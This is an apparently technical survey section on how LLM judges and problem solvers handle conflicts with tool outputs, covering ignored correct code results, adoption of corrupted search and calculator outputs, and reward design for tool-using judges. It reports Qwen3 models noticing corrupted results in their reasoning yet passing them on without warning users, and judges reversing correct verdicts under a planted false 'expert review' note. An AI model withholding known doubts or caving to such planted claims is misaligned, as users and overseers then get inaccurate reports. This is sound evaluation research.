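If a judge always gets a three-option problem wrong, it passes none of the correct responses and half of the wrong ones, so $D = -0.5$. Zhou and colleagues give this explanation for the below-chance accuracy they observed on hard reasoning problems, some of which had three options. With ten options, the worst case is only −0.11, because the judge's wrong answer seldom matches the wrong answer in the response.

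A tool can improve on the judge's own answer only if the judge defers to it when they conflict. The judge should nearly always defer if the tool is much more accurate, according to the earlier conflict calculation.

### Solvers that ignore their own code

The most detailed numbers on how models handle conflicts between their reasoning and tool output come from models that solve problems rather than judges. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied open models trained with reinforcement learning to write and run Python while working on mathematics. An LLM audited more than 32,000 of their solutions. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers contained a contradiction between the model's reasoning and the output of its code. In more than half of the conflicts, the model followed its own reasoning.

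Sometimes the output it rejected was right. One problem asks for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve $y = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - 9$. The squared distance is

$$x^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - 9\right)^2,$$

which is smallest when $x^2 = 16$, where it equals 17. The code returned 17. The model's own reasoning had reached 18, and it answered 18. Xu, Ji and colleagues call this failure "Tool Ignored". They measured it for four models on four datasets, and it made up at least 15% of the wrong answers in every one of the 16 combinations.

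The same cases make up a larger percentage of a model's errors than of all its problems. For a model that solves 55% of its problems, about the average for the 7-billion-parameter models in the study, 15% of errors would be about 7% of all problems.

The category also mixes overruling with misreading. The auditing model labeled these cases by checking whether the code had returned a correct result when the final answer was wrong. It was not instructed to identify why the solver failed to use that result. The category would therefore include a solver that misread 17 as the distance, when it was the squared distance, and then squared it. The contradictions in the first part of the audit are better evidence of overruling, because the auditor had to determine which side the solver had accepted.

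Some of this behaviour may come from the prompt. The standard prompt for SimpleTIR, one of the model families in the study, describes the code's result as only auxiliary and includes the line "you can choose to believe or not believe it". TIR-Judge's reward leaves the judge similarly free to disregard the output, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the verdict follows from it.

A model should not always accept a tool's result, either. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2026) told models to answer each question twice, once from memory alone and once using only tools. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted on 14.1% of the questions. The tool answer was right on 7.2% of all questions, the memory answer on 2.7%, and neither on 4.2%. With Qwen2.5-72B, the memory answer was right on 11.6% of questions where the two conflicted, and the tool answer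 on 8.3%. These are older models, and the tools were not necessarily at fault, because the models chose the calls and interpreted the outputs. Still, always favouring the tool would have made Qwen2.5-72B less accurate than always favouring memory.

### A threshold for trusting the tool

An interpreter runs code exactly, so when its output is wrong the cause usually lies in the code. Xu, Ji and colleagues therefore decide whether to trust an output by measuring how confident the model was when it wrote the code. At each position in the program, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The method takes the highest of these probabilities at each of the $n$ positions and computes their geometric mean:

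$$C = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \max_{v}\, p_i(v)\right)^{1/n}.$$

Here $p_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$. After the code has run, the system pauses the model and inserts a sentence in the model's voice. If $C$ is at least a threshold $\lambda$, set to 0.96, the sentence expresses great confidence in the code and says to believe the result. If $C$ is lower, the sentence expresses no confidence in the code and suggests improving it or changing the line of reasoning. The method requires no training.

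It raised average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model, and made ignored results a smaller share of the remaining errors. The gains varied by benchmark. SimpleTIR-7B rose from 30.1% to 46.7% on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, but only from 82.1% to 83.2% on MATH-500. Minerva accounts for about two thirds of that model's average gain. The largest average gain, for ReTool-32B, came mostly from two competition sets with only 30 and 40 problems, where a few more correct answers raise accuracy substantially.

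Accuracy fell when the threshold $\lambda$ was so low that the model always received the instruction to trust the code, and also when it was so high that the model never did. Values between 0.93 and 0.98 worked about equally well. The benefit therefore came from separating trustworthy outputs from doubtful ones, which a general instruction to obey the tool would not do.

These tests did not include a judge, and the formula has two weaknesses that would matter if a judge were used. First, averaging over a long program can hide a single doubtful choice. Suppose a judge must choose between counting capital Os and counting all Os, gives its preferred option a probability of 0.5, and gives every other token a probability of 1. In a program of 100 tokens, $C = 0.5^{1/100} \approx 0.993$, well above the threshold. In a call of 10 tokens, $C \approx 0.933$, and the judge would be told to think again.

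The second weakness is that confidence in the code doesn't show whether the judge has confidently misunderstood the prompt. A judge certain that only capitals count would be told to trust its own wrong program. Xu, Ji and colleagues found that $C$ rises with the quality of the reasoning before the code, as scored by a separate model, but on mathematics problems that reasoning seldom depends on how to interpret a user's request.

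### Values the model remembers

A model can also reject an output because it remembers a different value. *ToolFailBench*, published in July 2026, tests this with 750 tasks that require a tool, drawn from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each simulated tool returns a value that differs from the one a model is likely to remember. The model chooses whether to call the tool, sees any result and writes an answer. A fixed rule and two LLM judges label the answer by majority vote.

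The 19 models in the main comparison received a result but did not use it on 0.67% to 30.43% of these tasks, with a median of 2.8%. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, followed by Llama-3.1-70B at 11.17%. The other 17 models were all at 5.48% or below, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 4.41%, GPT-5.4-Mini at 5.48% and Grok-4.3 at 1.74%.

These rates count all 750 tasks, including those where the model never called the tool. Among only the tasks where the model called the tool, the rate rises to about 38% for Llama-3.1-8B and about 6.4% for GPT-5.4-Mini. Every model except Llama-3.1-8B skipped the call more often than it ignored the result, with skipped calls on 12% to 29% of tasks. A judge that skips the call has no tool output to overrule, but its score still rests on its own estimate.

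Models ignored some types of value more often than others. By the fixed rule alone, which is stricter than the majority vote because it can miss paraphrases, the 17 models other than the Llamas ignored a median of 12.24% of results in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. The finance tasks use values such as share prices and market capitalisations, for which models may have plausible figures in memory. That would fit Lee and colleagues' finding that judges resist references more when they have strong beliefs about the subject, although *ToolFailBench* doesn't establish where the competing values came from. The labels for ignored results are also less certain, with chance-corrected agreement among the three raters of 0.53, compared with 0.78 for skipped calls.

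The rates look low next to those from the mathematics solvers, but the denominators differ, and so do the tasks. A model that looks up a share price has at most a remembered number to compare with the result, whereas a solver has often written out a full derivation before its code runs. A judge that counts the words in a poem before calling a word counter is more like the solver.

### When the output is deliberately false

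*ToolFailBench* and Lee and colleagues' study both deliberately insert false values. A model that rejects them may have its facts right and be mistaken only about what the task requires. A human examiner who saw Bing Russell wrongly listed as Mowgli's enemy in an answer key would probably report a misprint, but the judges could only choose between correct and incorrect.

Lee and colleagues reply that a judge should apply the reference it receives, even when the reference contradicts what the judge learned in training. Facts change, so a reference can be newer than the judge's training data, and some datasets use counterfactual answers on purpose. These are good reasons to count verdicts that overrule the reference as errors, but the size of the drop depends on how implausible the references are. Llama-3.3-70B lost 33 points on one dataset when the false references were random and 3.5 points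 when they were plausible. True outputs are seldom as implausible as a random swap, so the larger figures don't estimate how often judges overrule true outputs.

They estimate something narrower. A judge can't compare an output directly with the truth, only with what it believes or has worked out. A correct output that contradicts the judge's own mistake can therefore look just as wrong to it as a false reference does. The rate at which a judge overrules correct outputs is roughly

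$$P(\text{strong conflict}) \times P(\text{overrules} \mid \text{strong conflict}),$$

and swapped references measure only the second factor. If a judge's own answer strongly conflicted with 5% of correct outputs and it overruled half of those, it would overrule 2.5% of correct outputs. The first factor depends on how often the judge is confidently wrong, which Zhou and colleagues' results suggest is more often on hard problems.

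Rejecting a false value can also be useful when a judge's tools sometimes fail. Training the judge to follow every output would encourage the opposite error, adoption, in which it accepts a false value. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) covers this error.

### True evidence against a false opinion

The results that Xu, Ji and colleagues' solvers ignored were correct, so the objection about false values doesn't apply to them. It doesn't apply to Brown and colleagues' experiments either. Their judges had working tools for running code, querying databases and inspecting files to decide whether another agent had completed a task, and everything they found was real. The only false item was a sentence in the prompt stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the attempt and reached the opposite verdict to the one the judge had given without that sentence.

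The four judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. On five datasets, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge got right without it. In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows into a new database. The judge queried the database and confirmed that all 200 rows were there, but still failed the agent.

Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, compare overturned verdicts with the judge's original runs. In 67% of these cases for Sonnet and 75% for Opus, the judge investigated much as before, stated the same correct conclusion, and then reversed it to agree with the note. This is overruling in the strict sense, except that the judge sided with someone else's belief instead of its own. The two open-weight judges more often cut the investigation short or invented a reason for the new verdict.

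The Claude judges changed correct verdicts slightly more often in runs where they took more steps, although this may be because difficult cases need more steps. The open-weight judges changed them less often when they took more steps. The kind of evidence may matter more than the number of steps. Judges changed fewer verdicts on SWE-bench Verified, where they could run tests, than on tasks that involved inspecting files, but Brown and colleagues did not directly measure how easy each task was to check.

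The note's wording also mattered. In a related test with Sonnet, a note that asserted a fault had much more effect than one that asked the judge to check for it, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". On four of the five datasets, a false note more easily turned a correct pass into a fail than a correct fail into a pass. The exception was again SWE-bench Verified, where the agents' own passing tests may have made it harder to argue for a fail.

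A one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable reduced the share of Sonnet's correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%, and the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. For a judge that is right 80% of the time without a note, these rates imply an accuracy of about 72% with the note alone and 78% with the warning added. The warning would lower accuracy only for a judge that was right less than about 58% of the time without a note. In practice, the warning's effect would also depend on how often earlier reviews are right, because the note in this experiment always contradicted the judge.

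## Does the judge notice when the tool is wrong?

Brown and colleagues' judges should have relied on their tools rather than on a false note. When a tool's output is wrong, the judge should instead reject it, without starting to reject correct outputs too. How hard this is depends partly on where the error comes from.

### Three sources of wrong output

A tool malfunctions when it returns something other than the result of the call, for example when a calculator gives 21 for (2 + 3) × 5. Calculators and code interpreters almost never do this. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) lists typical errors for a range of tools, and marks faults in the tool itself as "NA" for calculators and interpreters doing mathematics.

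When an interpreter's output is wrong, the usual cause is a faulty call, such as a program that contains only half of the poem.

Search engines and other models are inexact tools. A search can fail because the query is ambiguous, the index is incomplete or the top page uses a word in a different sense. The page itself may also be wrong. A model that summarises a document for the judge can misstate it even if the request was clear.

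| Source of the error | Where it is likely | What repeating the call does | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Rare in calculators and interpreters | Gives the same wrong output if the fault persists | A test on a case with a known answer |
| Faulty call | Interpreters, calculators, search queries | Gives the same wrong output if the tool is deterministic | Comparing the call with the prompt |
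| Inexact source | Search engines, other models | May give a different output, right or wrong | An independent source |

Many experiments alter the output of a correct call. This imitates a malfunction, which is the rarest kind of error for a code interpreter, and it produces a number that doesn't match the program. When the program itself is wrong, the output still matches it, so real errors may be harder to notice than the ones in these experiments.

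### A broken calculator

Sun, Min and colleagues tested five models that are now old. They generated 300 problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with three whole numbers and two operations, and put a calculator's output in the prompt. To simulate a broken calculator, they replaced a digit, inserted or removed digits, or flipped the sign.

| Model | Correct, best result without calculator | Correct, working calculator | Correct, broken calculator | Outputs correctly accepted or rejected |
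|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85% | 99% | 23% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 98% | 76% | 92% |
| Command-R | 63% | 86% | 16% | 62% |
| Command-R+ | 77% | 94% | 57% | 83% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 90% | 98% | 84% | 92% |

All five models did worse with the broken calculator than without one. They tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it.

The last column comes from a simpler task, in which the models only had to accept or reject each of 300 correct and 300 wrong outputs. A model that accepted everything would score 50%. GPT-3.5 scored 79%, so it must have rejected at least 58% of the wrong outputs. It could often recognise errors that it would have copied when solving the problems with the broken calculator, where it gave the right answer only 23% of the time.

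A one-line warning that the tool might be wrong helped the weaker models most. When the models reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy with the broken calculator from 46% to 81%, and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%. But on the accept-or-reject task, warnings also led GPT-3.5 and Command-R to reject many correct outputs. Reasoning first also caused false rejections, mostly because the models miscopied the problem while working it out.

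Whether the models rejected a wrong output depended more on how many characters had changed than on the size of the numerical error. They rejected far fewer wrong outputs when the correct answer was above a million. They detected errors more often on problems they could solve, but GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and Command-R+ also rejected most wrong outputs on problems they couldn't solve. A model can detect an impossible sign or last digit without working out the full answer.

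Inexact tools were harder to assess. GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro checked the object detector and the action planner of a simulated household robot, and their best F1 scores were between 60 and 69 out of 100. They often rejected object detector outputs whose mistakes were irrelevant to the robot's task.

### Fourteen newer models

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, September 2026) reported a larger test of 14 models, including Gemini-3.7-flash, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and four versions of Qwen3. The models were answering questions rather than acting as judges. They called the tools themselves, and the researchers altered the tools' outputs.

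In the web search task, the models answered 418 factual questions. Another LLM rewrote the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one. Other versions supported the answer to an unrelated question ("11" as the chancellor) or an invented name or value. In a summarising task, a second model (a sub-agent) reported on papers and novels, and the researchers either replaced one of its main claims with a false one or added a false claim.

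The code executor had to evaluate 300 expressions with one operation each, such as a multiplication or a logarithm. The researchers replaced every number $o$ that the program printed with

$$o' = s\,o\,r^{d}, \qquad r = 1 + \frac{p}{100},$$

where $s$ and $d$ were each $+1$ or $-1$ equally often. Under mild corruption, $p$ was between 1 and 100, so the number grew or shrank by a factor of at most 2. Under severe corruption, the factor was between about 2 and 101. Half of the outputs also changed sign, even under mild corruption.

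The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the altered content reached the final answer, among cases in which a tool returned that content. For the code executor, the denominator is all scheduled runs. The override rate is the adoption rate on problems that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. In an override, a wrong tool output replaces the model's correct answer, which is the opposite of a judge overruling a correct output.

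| Tool | Adoption, plausible or mild corruption | Override, same corruption | Adoption, other corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% | 12.6% (unrelated answer), 36.9% (invented) |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% (added claim) |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% (severe) |

The averages combine models with very different adoption rates. With mildly corrupted code output, Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the wrong results, while GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4%. Four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) took only a search test with 90 questions. They adopted the plausible wrong answer in 49% to 59% of cases, and in 33% to 40% of the cases where they had answered correctly without searching.

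A judge that adopts a wrong number doesn't always reach a wrong verdict. The eucalyptus poem's count of 321 would have to rise by at least 9% to reach the required 350. Mild corruption would do that about 13% of the time, ignoring that the result would rarely be a whole number. The risk is greatest for scores near a threshold, where a small, plausible error can change the verdict.

### Noticing without acting

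The models' reasoning often included doubts about a wrong output that they passed on anyway. Yang and colleagues examined the full reasoning of two Qwen3 models in runs where the models adopted a mildly corrupted code result. Qwen3-30B's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of 355 such runs and the correct value in 73%, but the model never warned the user. Qwen3-235B's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96% of 173 runs, and the model warned the user in 7%. Complaints about rounding or formatting could count as conflicts. The figures also exclude runs in which the model's doubts led it to reject the output.

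Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a wrong search or code result contained a warning. Excluding Muse-Glimmer-30B, the figure was 1.5%.

In three of the models, a simple classifier could also tell from the internal activations whether the code result the model went on to accept was correct or corrupted. It scored between 0.993 and 1.000, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This doesn't establish that the models used the information.

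Six of the models also received the same wrong numbers in other forms. They adopted the number 40.2% of the time when it came from the code executor, 3.8% when it appeared under a heading marked "Context", and 1.8% when it was part of the user's message. They did use numbers from users, answering about 97% of problems correctly when the user supplied a correct number, compared with about 86% when they had no number.

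When the number came in the prompt, the models also had no tool to call, so the comparison changed more than the wording. The change made little difference for the sub-agent's summaries, and for search the adoption rate was slightly higher with user text (77.4% against 75.4%). A model can't check a recent fact by working it out, as it can with a sum. The code result suggests that it could matter whether a judge sees the output of its own call, as TIR-Judge does, or receives it in a new prompt, as the final model in Findeis and colleagues' agent does.

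### Why models accept wrong output

Difficulty explains part of the pattern. Under mild corruption, models adopted 13% of wrong results for addition and 57% for logarithms. Being able to solve a problem only partly protected models from adopting a wrong result. The override rate of 33.5% and the average accuracy of 85% without the tool imply that models adopted nearly half of the wrong results on problems they couldn't solve reliably.

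Models accept wrong tool output more often when it is plausible. They adopted a corrupted number 56% of the time when it kept its sign and 15% of the time when the sign flipped. The 56% figure is probably more relevant to judges, because a program that skips a stanza when counting returns a believable number rather than a negative one. In search, the models accepted an invented name or value about three times as often as a real answer to an unrelated question, perhaps because the invented one fitted the question.

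The judges that Lee and colleagues tested showed the same preference, following plausible false references more often than random ones.

Ability alone doesn't explain why some models adopt wrong results more often than others. GPT-5.4-nano and Muse-Glimmer-30B both solved about 93% of the calculations without the tool, yet GPT-5.4-nano adopted wrong results 12 times as often. Training is a likely reason, though the experiment can't identify which part of it. The Qwen3 versions that reason at length adopted fewer mildly corrupted code results than the versions that don't. The rates were 19% and 38% for the larger model, and 39% and 52% for the smaller.

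Larger models were generally less trusting in this study, but Wang and Vemuri (2026) found a larger model more trusting in *When the Tool Decides*. They gave Qwen2.5 models a learned tool that predicts a scientific paper's subject from its place in a citation network. The tool was right on only 30% to 71% of papers, depending on how similar the neighbouring papers were. The smallest model that could use the tool, with 1.5 billion parameters, agreed with it about 60% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter model agreed about 98% of the time. The prompt told the models to consult their tools, which may have encouraged some of this deference.

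The tool could also return a score that flagged doubtful predictions, but in 83% of cases the 7-billion-parameter model made only one call, usually for the prediction itself. Such cues might not have helped much anyway. Wang and Vemuri estimated that an ideal rule using four of them, including the tool's stated confidence, to choose between the tool and the alternatives would achieve between a sixth and a third of the accuracy gain available from always making the best choice.

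The effect of a model's confidence is harder to test, because Yang and colleagues didn't measure confidence directly. Models adopted wrong search results less often for facts that never change (60%) than for facts that change quickly (77%). Among questions they could answer without searching, the rates were almost the same (54% for facts that never change and 56% for facts that change quickly). Most of the gap therefore seems to come from whether models could answer without searching, but even when they could, they often adopted the wrong result. All 14 models named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they had no tool, but several switched to Albert II after a corrupted search.

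### Too much trust and too little

These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, in which models ignored correct tool results. How often a model uses correct outputs is separate from how often it uses wrong ones, and each study measures mainly one of these rates. With the code executor, the six models above answered 99.8% of problems correctly when the output was right, but they also adopted 40.2% of mildly corrupted outputs.

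The studies disagree partly because they define errors differently. *ToolFailBench* counts it as a failure when a model prefers a remembered value to the tool's, while Yang and colleagues count it as a success if the remembered value is right. In both studies, models mostly believe what they look up. *ToolFailBench* reports a low rate of ignored results, and Yang and colleagues report a high adoption rate for search.

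The real exception is the mathematics solvers studied by Xu, Ji and colleagues. They had often written out a derivation before their code ran, and in some cases their prompt made using the result optional. The models in the overreliance study had one-step calculations and were told to use the tool. A model may stick to an answer it has already committed to, but it has no such answer if it leaves the whole calculation to the tool.

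If a judge favors whichever count it gets first, one that counts the words itself before calling the counter would tend to overrule correct counts, and one that calls the counter first would tend to adopt wrong ones. Neither study varied only the order, so this is still a hypothesis. Difficulty could also cause both errors, because a model's own working is less reliable on hard problems, whether the model uses it as the answer or to check the tool.

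### Rejecting bad output without rejecting good output

Rejecting a wrong output helps only if the judge has something better to use. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this by comparing correct tool output, misleading output and no useful output within the same procedure. In a small trial, Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% of school mathematics problems with a working calculator, 14% with a corrupted one and 52% when it had to rely on its own ability. On FEVER, a fact-checking task close to what a judge does, the corresponding figures were 84%, 11% and 67%.

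These numbers give a rough limit on how unreliable a tool can be before a model is better off without it. If the tool is misleading on a share $f$ of problems, it still raises average accuracy as long as

$$f < \frac{A_{\text{correct}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{correct}} - A_{\text{misleading}}},$$

where $A$ is the model's accuracy in each condition. The limit is about 45% for the calculator and 23% for fact-checking. An interpreter's error rate should normally be far lower, so a judge that distrusted it in general would lose more than it gained. The judge has to pick out the wrong outputs, as the earlier rule for overruling requires.

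Search results can lower a model's accuracy even when no one has tampered with them. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that direct access to tools lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 44.9% to 39.9%, which they attribute to search results displacing correct knowledge. When the model used explicit reasoning, adding tools lowered its accuracy from 50.0% to 45.5%.

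Yang and colleagues tried several ways of making models more selective. Three were prompt instructions, which they tested on six models with plausible or mild corruption. "Accuracy" in the table means accuracy when the tool output is correct.

| Instruction | Code adoption | Search adoption | Search accuracy | Sub-agent adoption | Sub-agent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 75.4% | 94.2% | 39.0% | 68.1% |
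| Compare the output with prior knowledge | 31.2% | 67.6% | 90.9% | 29.3% | 63.7% |
| Check conflicts with another tool call | 30.4% | 70.0% | 94.2% | 35.2% | 69.9% |
| Tell the user about conflicts | 38.6% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.0% | 66.4% |

Accuracy with correct code output stayed at 99.8% or above throughout. The instruction to check with another call had the best balance, but no instruction came close to solving the problem. Results again differed between models in ways the averages don't show. Comparing outputs with prior knowledge cut Qwen3-30B's search accuracy from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five models' accuracy changed by less than one point. With the code executor, GPT-5.4-mini benefited most from comparing, and GPT-5.4-nano from checking.

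Labelling search results as having low reliability reduced adoption of wrong results from 75.4% to 70.3%. Training three models further to prefer responses that resisted wrong results reduced adoption by 1 to 5 percentage points, but also lowered accuracy with correct results by up to 1.7 points. Training GPT-OSS-20B on examples of successful tool use raised adoption of wrong results by 12 points and lowered accuracy with correct results by 11.

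The researchers also changed the models' internal activations directly. With a small change, Qwen3-30B adopted wrong code results 45% of the time instead of 58%, and its accuracy when the results were correct was unaffected. The largest change reduced adoption of wrong results to 3%, but accuracy with correct results fell from 100% to 10%.

A second call helps only if it can expose the error. In the code experiment, the corruption factor was fixed for each problem, so repeating a calculation gave the same wrong number. Printing the number 1 would have revealed the factor. A judge could also test a word counter on a short sentence, but this wouldn't reveal a stanza missing from the real call. To find the missing stanza, the judge would have to compare the text in the program with the response.

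Extra checks also use up calls. Xu and colleagues found that Gemini-2.5-flash sometimes judged less accurately with tools than without, because it reached the call limit before finishing.

### Tests on judges

None of these experiments altered the output of a tool that a judge had called while scoring a response, so it is unknown how often such judges adopt wrong output. The closest findings come from judges that received imperfect evidence or whose main task was to check a tool's output.

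Judges can inherit errors from an incomplete reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that were wrong according to the reference answers but correct according to human annotators. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that saw retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. In a larger set of 624 answers, judging by the reference alone produced 66 false fails and five false passes. A judge can therefore usually trust a match with such a reference, but should look for more evidence when there is no match.

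A judge's own solution is another possible check. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges solved each problem before assessing someone else's answer. They caught more wrong answers when their own solution was right but became less accurate when their solution was wrong. Zhang and colleagues found the same dependence on a good fallback.

Judges can do well when checking the tool is their only task. *SynthTools* (2025) gave an LLM judge a tool's specification, a call and the response, and asked only whether the response was correct. The judge was right in 680 of 698 cases. Some of these cases were deliberate mismatches, which may be easier to spot than a plausible wrong number.

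*Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026) tests something closer to a faulty call. LLMs write programs that simulate a system, and judges decide whether to trust the programs' predictions of what would happen if something changed. One of the judges can run the program for up to eight turns. On one group of programs, a check against past records accepted 95% of the predictions. The paper's own method, Vouch, accepted 81%, none of which were wrong.

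A judge's rejection can be tested. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a model that judges code writes and runs its own tests, then submits a verdict and a small program that generates one input. An external checker tests whether the code fails on that input. A judge that suspected its word counter could similarly supply a short text that the counter miscounts.

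## How much of a judge's error comes from reading the tool?

Researchers usually test tool-using judges end to end. They compare the judge's verdicts with reference labels, do the same for a judge without tools, and report the difference. This shows whether tools help overall, but not whether a wrong verdict came from the choice of test, the tool call, the tool itself or the judge's reading of the output.

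### Apple's evaluation agent

Findeis and colleagues tested their agent in 2025, mainly with GPT-4o, now an old model. The agent's largest gain came on 310 pairs of solutions to competition programming problems. Each pair had one correct solution and one faulty solution written by GPT-4. The judge prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark, a strong text-only baseline, agreed with the reference labels 38% of the time, and the agent built on top of it agreed 72% of the time.

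Part of this gain has little to do with detecting faults. Random choice would have scored 50%, but all the text-only judges scored between 26% and 42%, possibly because they favoured the style of GPT-4's code. Losing that preference alone would have raised the baseline by 12 points, which leaves 22 points for identifying the program that worked.

The same approach helped much less with mathematics. On 116 school problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the agents stayed near 56%, below the text-only Arena-Hard prompt. On another set of 483 problems, the agent raised agreement from 87.9% to 92.6%. On easy coding pairs, where text-only judges based on GPT-4-class models already scored above 97%, adding the agent lowered scores by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues suspect that running code added noise.

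The setup around the tools affected the judge's performance as much as the tools did. In one test, the judge chose between two long factual answers, one with planted errors. Without tools, GPT-4o scored 63% with a one-line prompt and 78% with the Arena-Hard prompt. With the agent, it scored 81% and 80%. Findeis and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search directly, without the agent's fixed sequence of steps, but its agreement did not notably improve on any of four datasets, including the programming pairs. With the Arena-Hard prompt, it often failed to give a verdict in the required format. Both setups could run code, so most of the difference probably comes from how the models chose tests, wrote calls, read the results and reported verdicts.

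Findeis and colleagues inspected 30 of the agent's failures by hand, all from chat and safety tasks outside the domains they had built the tools for. In nine, the agent used the wrong tool. For example, it sometimes fact-checked two responses to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one, when it should have chosen the refusal. In 18, the verdict was wrong with or without tools. Six failures fall into both groups, so nine fit neither.

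These categories don't include misreading. A failure that also occurs without tools could still involve a misread result, and so could any of the nine unclassified cases. The sample contains no failures from the coding and mathematics pairs, where code results matter most.

### TIR-Judge on requirements that a program can check

The most informative results for Xu and colleagues' TIR-Judge come from IFEval, a set of prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as how many times a letter must appear. A judge that writes the right program and reads its output correctly should make few mistakes on these prompts. The table shows accuracy in percent. The "Distill" version of TIR-Judge first learned from examples generated by Gemini-2.5-Flash, while "Zero" learned only from its own successful runs.

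| Judge | Scoring one response at a time, text only | Same, with interpreter | Choosing between two, text only | Same, with interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 55.2 | 49.8 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 57.4 | 34.0 | 58.4 | 60.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.9 | 73.5 | 75.0 | 84.0 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | – | 77.8 | – | 80.8 |
| TIR-Judge-Distill 8B | – | 83.0 | – | 85.7 |

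"Untrained" here means not trained as a judge by Xu and colleagues. Qwen3-8B fell from 57.4% to 34.0%, which is worse than guessing. When a judge scores responses one at a time, a tie earns half a point, so a judge that gave every response a 5 would score 50%. To reach 34.0%, Qwen3-8B must have scored the worse response higher 32 percentage points more often than it scored the better one higher, unless missing scores counted as errors. On IFBench, which includes requirements that programs can't check, it fell from 55.9% to 27.1% in the same setting.

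Random misreadings would pull accuracy towards 50% but not below it. A consistent misreading could push it lower, for example if the judge treated minimums as maximums. But with the same interpreter, the model improved slightly on IFEval when it chose between two responses, so a general inability to read results is less likely. The model may have had trouble turning its findings into a number, or ending with a number at all. Xu and colleagues do not explain the fall.

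After training, the 8-billion-parameter judges still got 17% to 22% of the IFEval comparisons wrong when they scored responses one at a time. Code errors explain little of this. Syntax and formatting errors together affected 1.4% of the Zero version's code and 3.8% of the Distill version's, and neither had any runtime errors. The Distill version was more accurate on IFEval despite having nearly three times as many code errors. Most of the mistakes must come from cases where the judge skipped the test, wrote a program that ran but measured the wrong thing, misread or overruled the output, or chose scores poorly.

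Xu and colleagues also trained a text-only judge on the same data. The judge with the interpreter was more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, and the text-only judge was slightly better on chat and safety. This comparison separates the benefit of the interpreter from the benefit of training, but it doesn't separate the steps in the judge's use of the interpreter.

### What the reward pays for

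TIR-Judge's reward for each run is

$$R = R_c \times \left(0.1 + 0.9\,\mathbb{1}[R_t = 1 \text{ and } R_f = 1]\right).$$

$R_c$, $R_t$ and $R_f$ are each 1 when a condition described earlier holds and 0 when it doesn't. $R_c$ requires a correct verdict, $R_t$ requires error-free code within the call limit, and $R_f$ requires the right format. For prompts about safety or general helpfulness, $R_f$ also requires that the judge used no tool. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't.

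Although no term in the reward compares the verdict with the tool's output, training can discourage misreading because a misread result usually leads to a wrong verdict. Suppose the judge is choosing between two responses, and following the output gives the right verdict with probability $t$. If the code and format are valid, a judge that follows the output gets an average reward of $t$, and a judge that always picks the other response gets $1-t$. The incentive to follow the output is the difference, $2t-1$.

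That incentive is 0.9 when $t = 0.95$ but only 0.2 when $t = 0.6$. Training therefore gives the judge little incentive to read faithfully on the kinds of prompts where it writes poor calls. If its calls were wrong more often than right on some kind of prompt, it would earn more reward by overruling them. This may improve accuracy, but it means that a high reward is not evidence of faithful reading.

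### Themis, tool by tool

Li and colleagues' results for Themis are from 2023 and mainly of historical interest. They compared it with an ordinary reward model also based on Vicuna-7B and trained on the same pairs of answers. The last two columns show Themis with part of its training left out. Each figure is the percentage of pairs in which the judge scored the better answer higher.

| Tool | Ordinary reward model | Themis | Not trained to predict tool outputs | Not trained to write rationales |
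|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 84.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Calculator | 94.2 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 96.8 |
| Weather | 83.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Code interpreter | 88.4 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| Translator | 33.7 | 90.9 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Wikipedia search | 92.6 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 92.5 |
| Google search | 72.4 | 64.9 | 62.7 | 63.4 |
| Calendar, then weather | 81.3 | 99.3 | 73.5 | 68.7 |
| All pairs | 75.6 | 93.3 | 90.9 | 89.3 |

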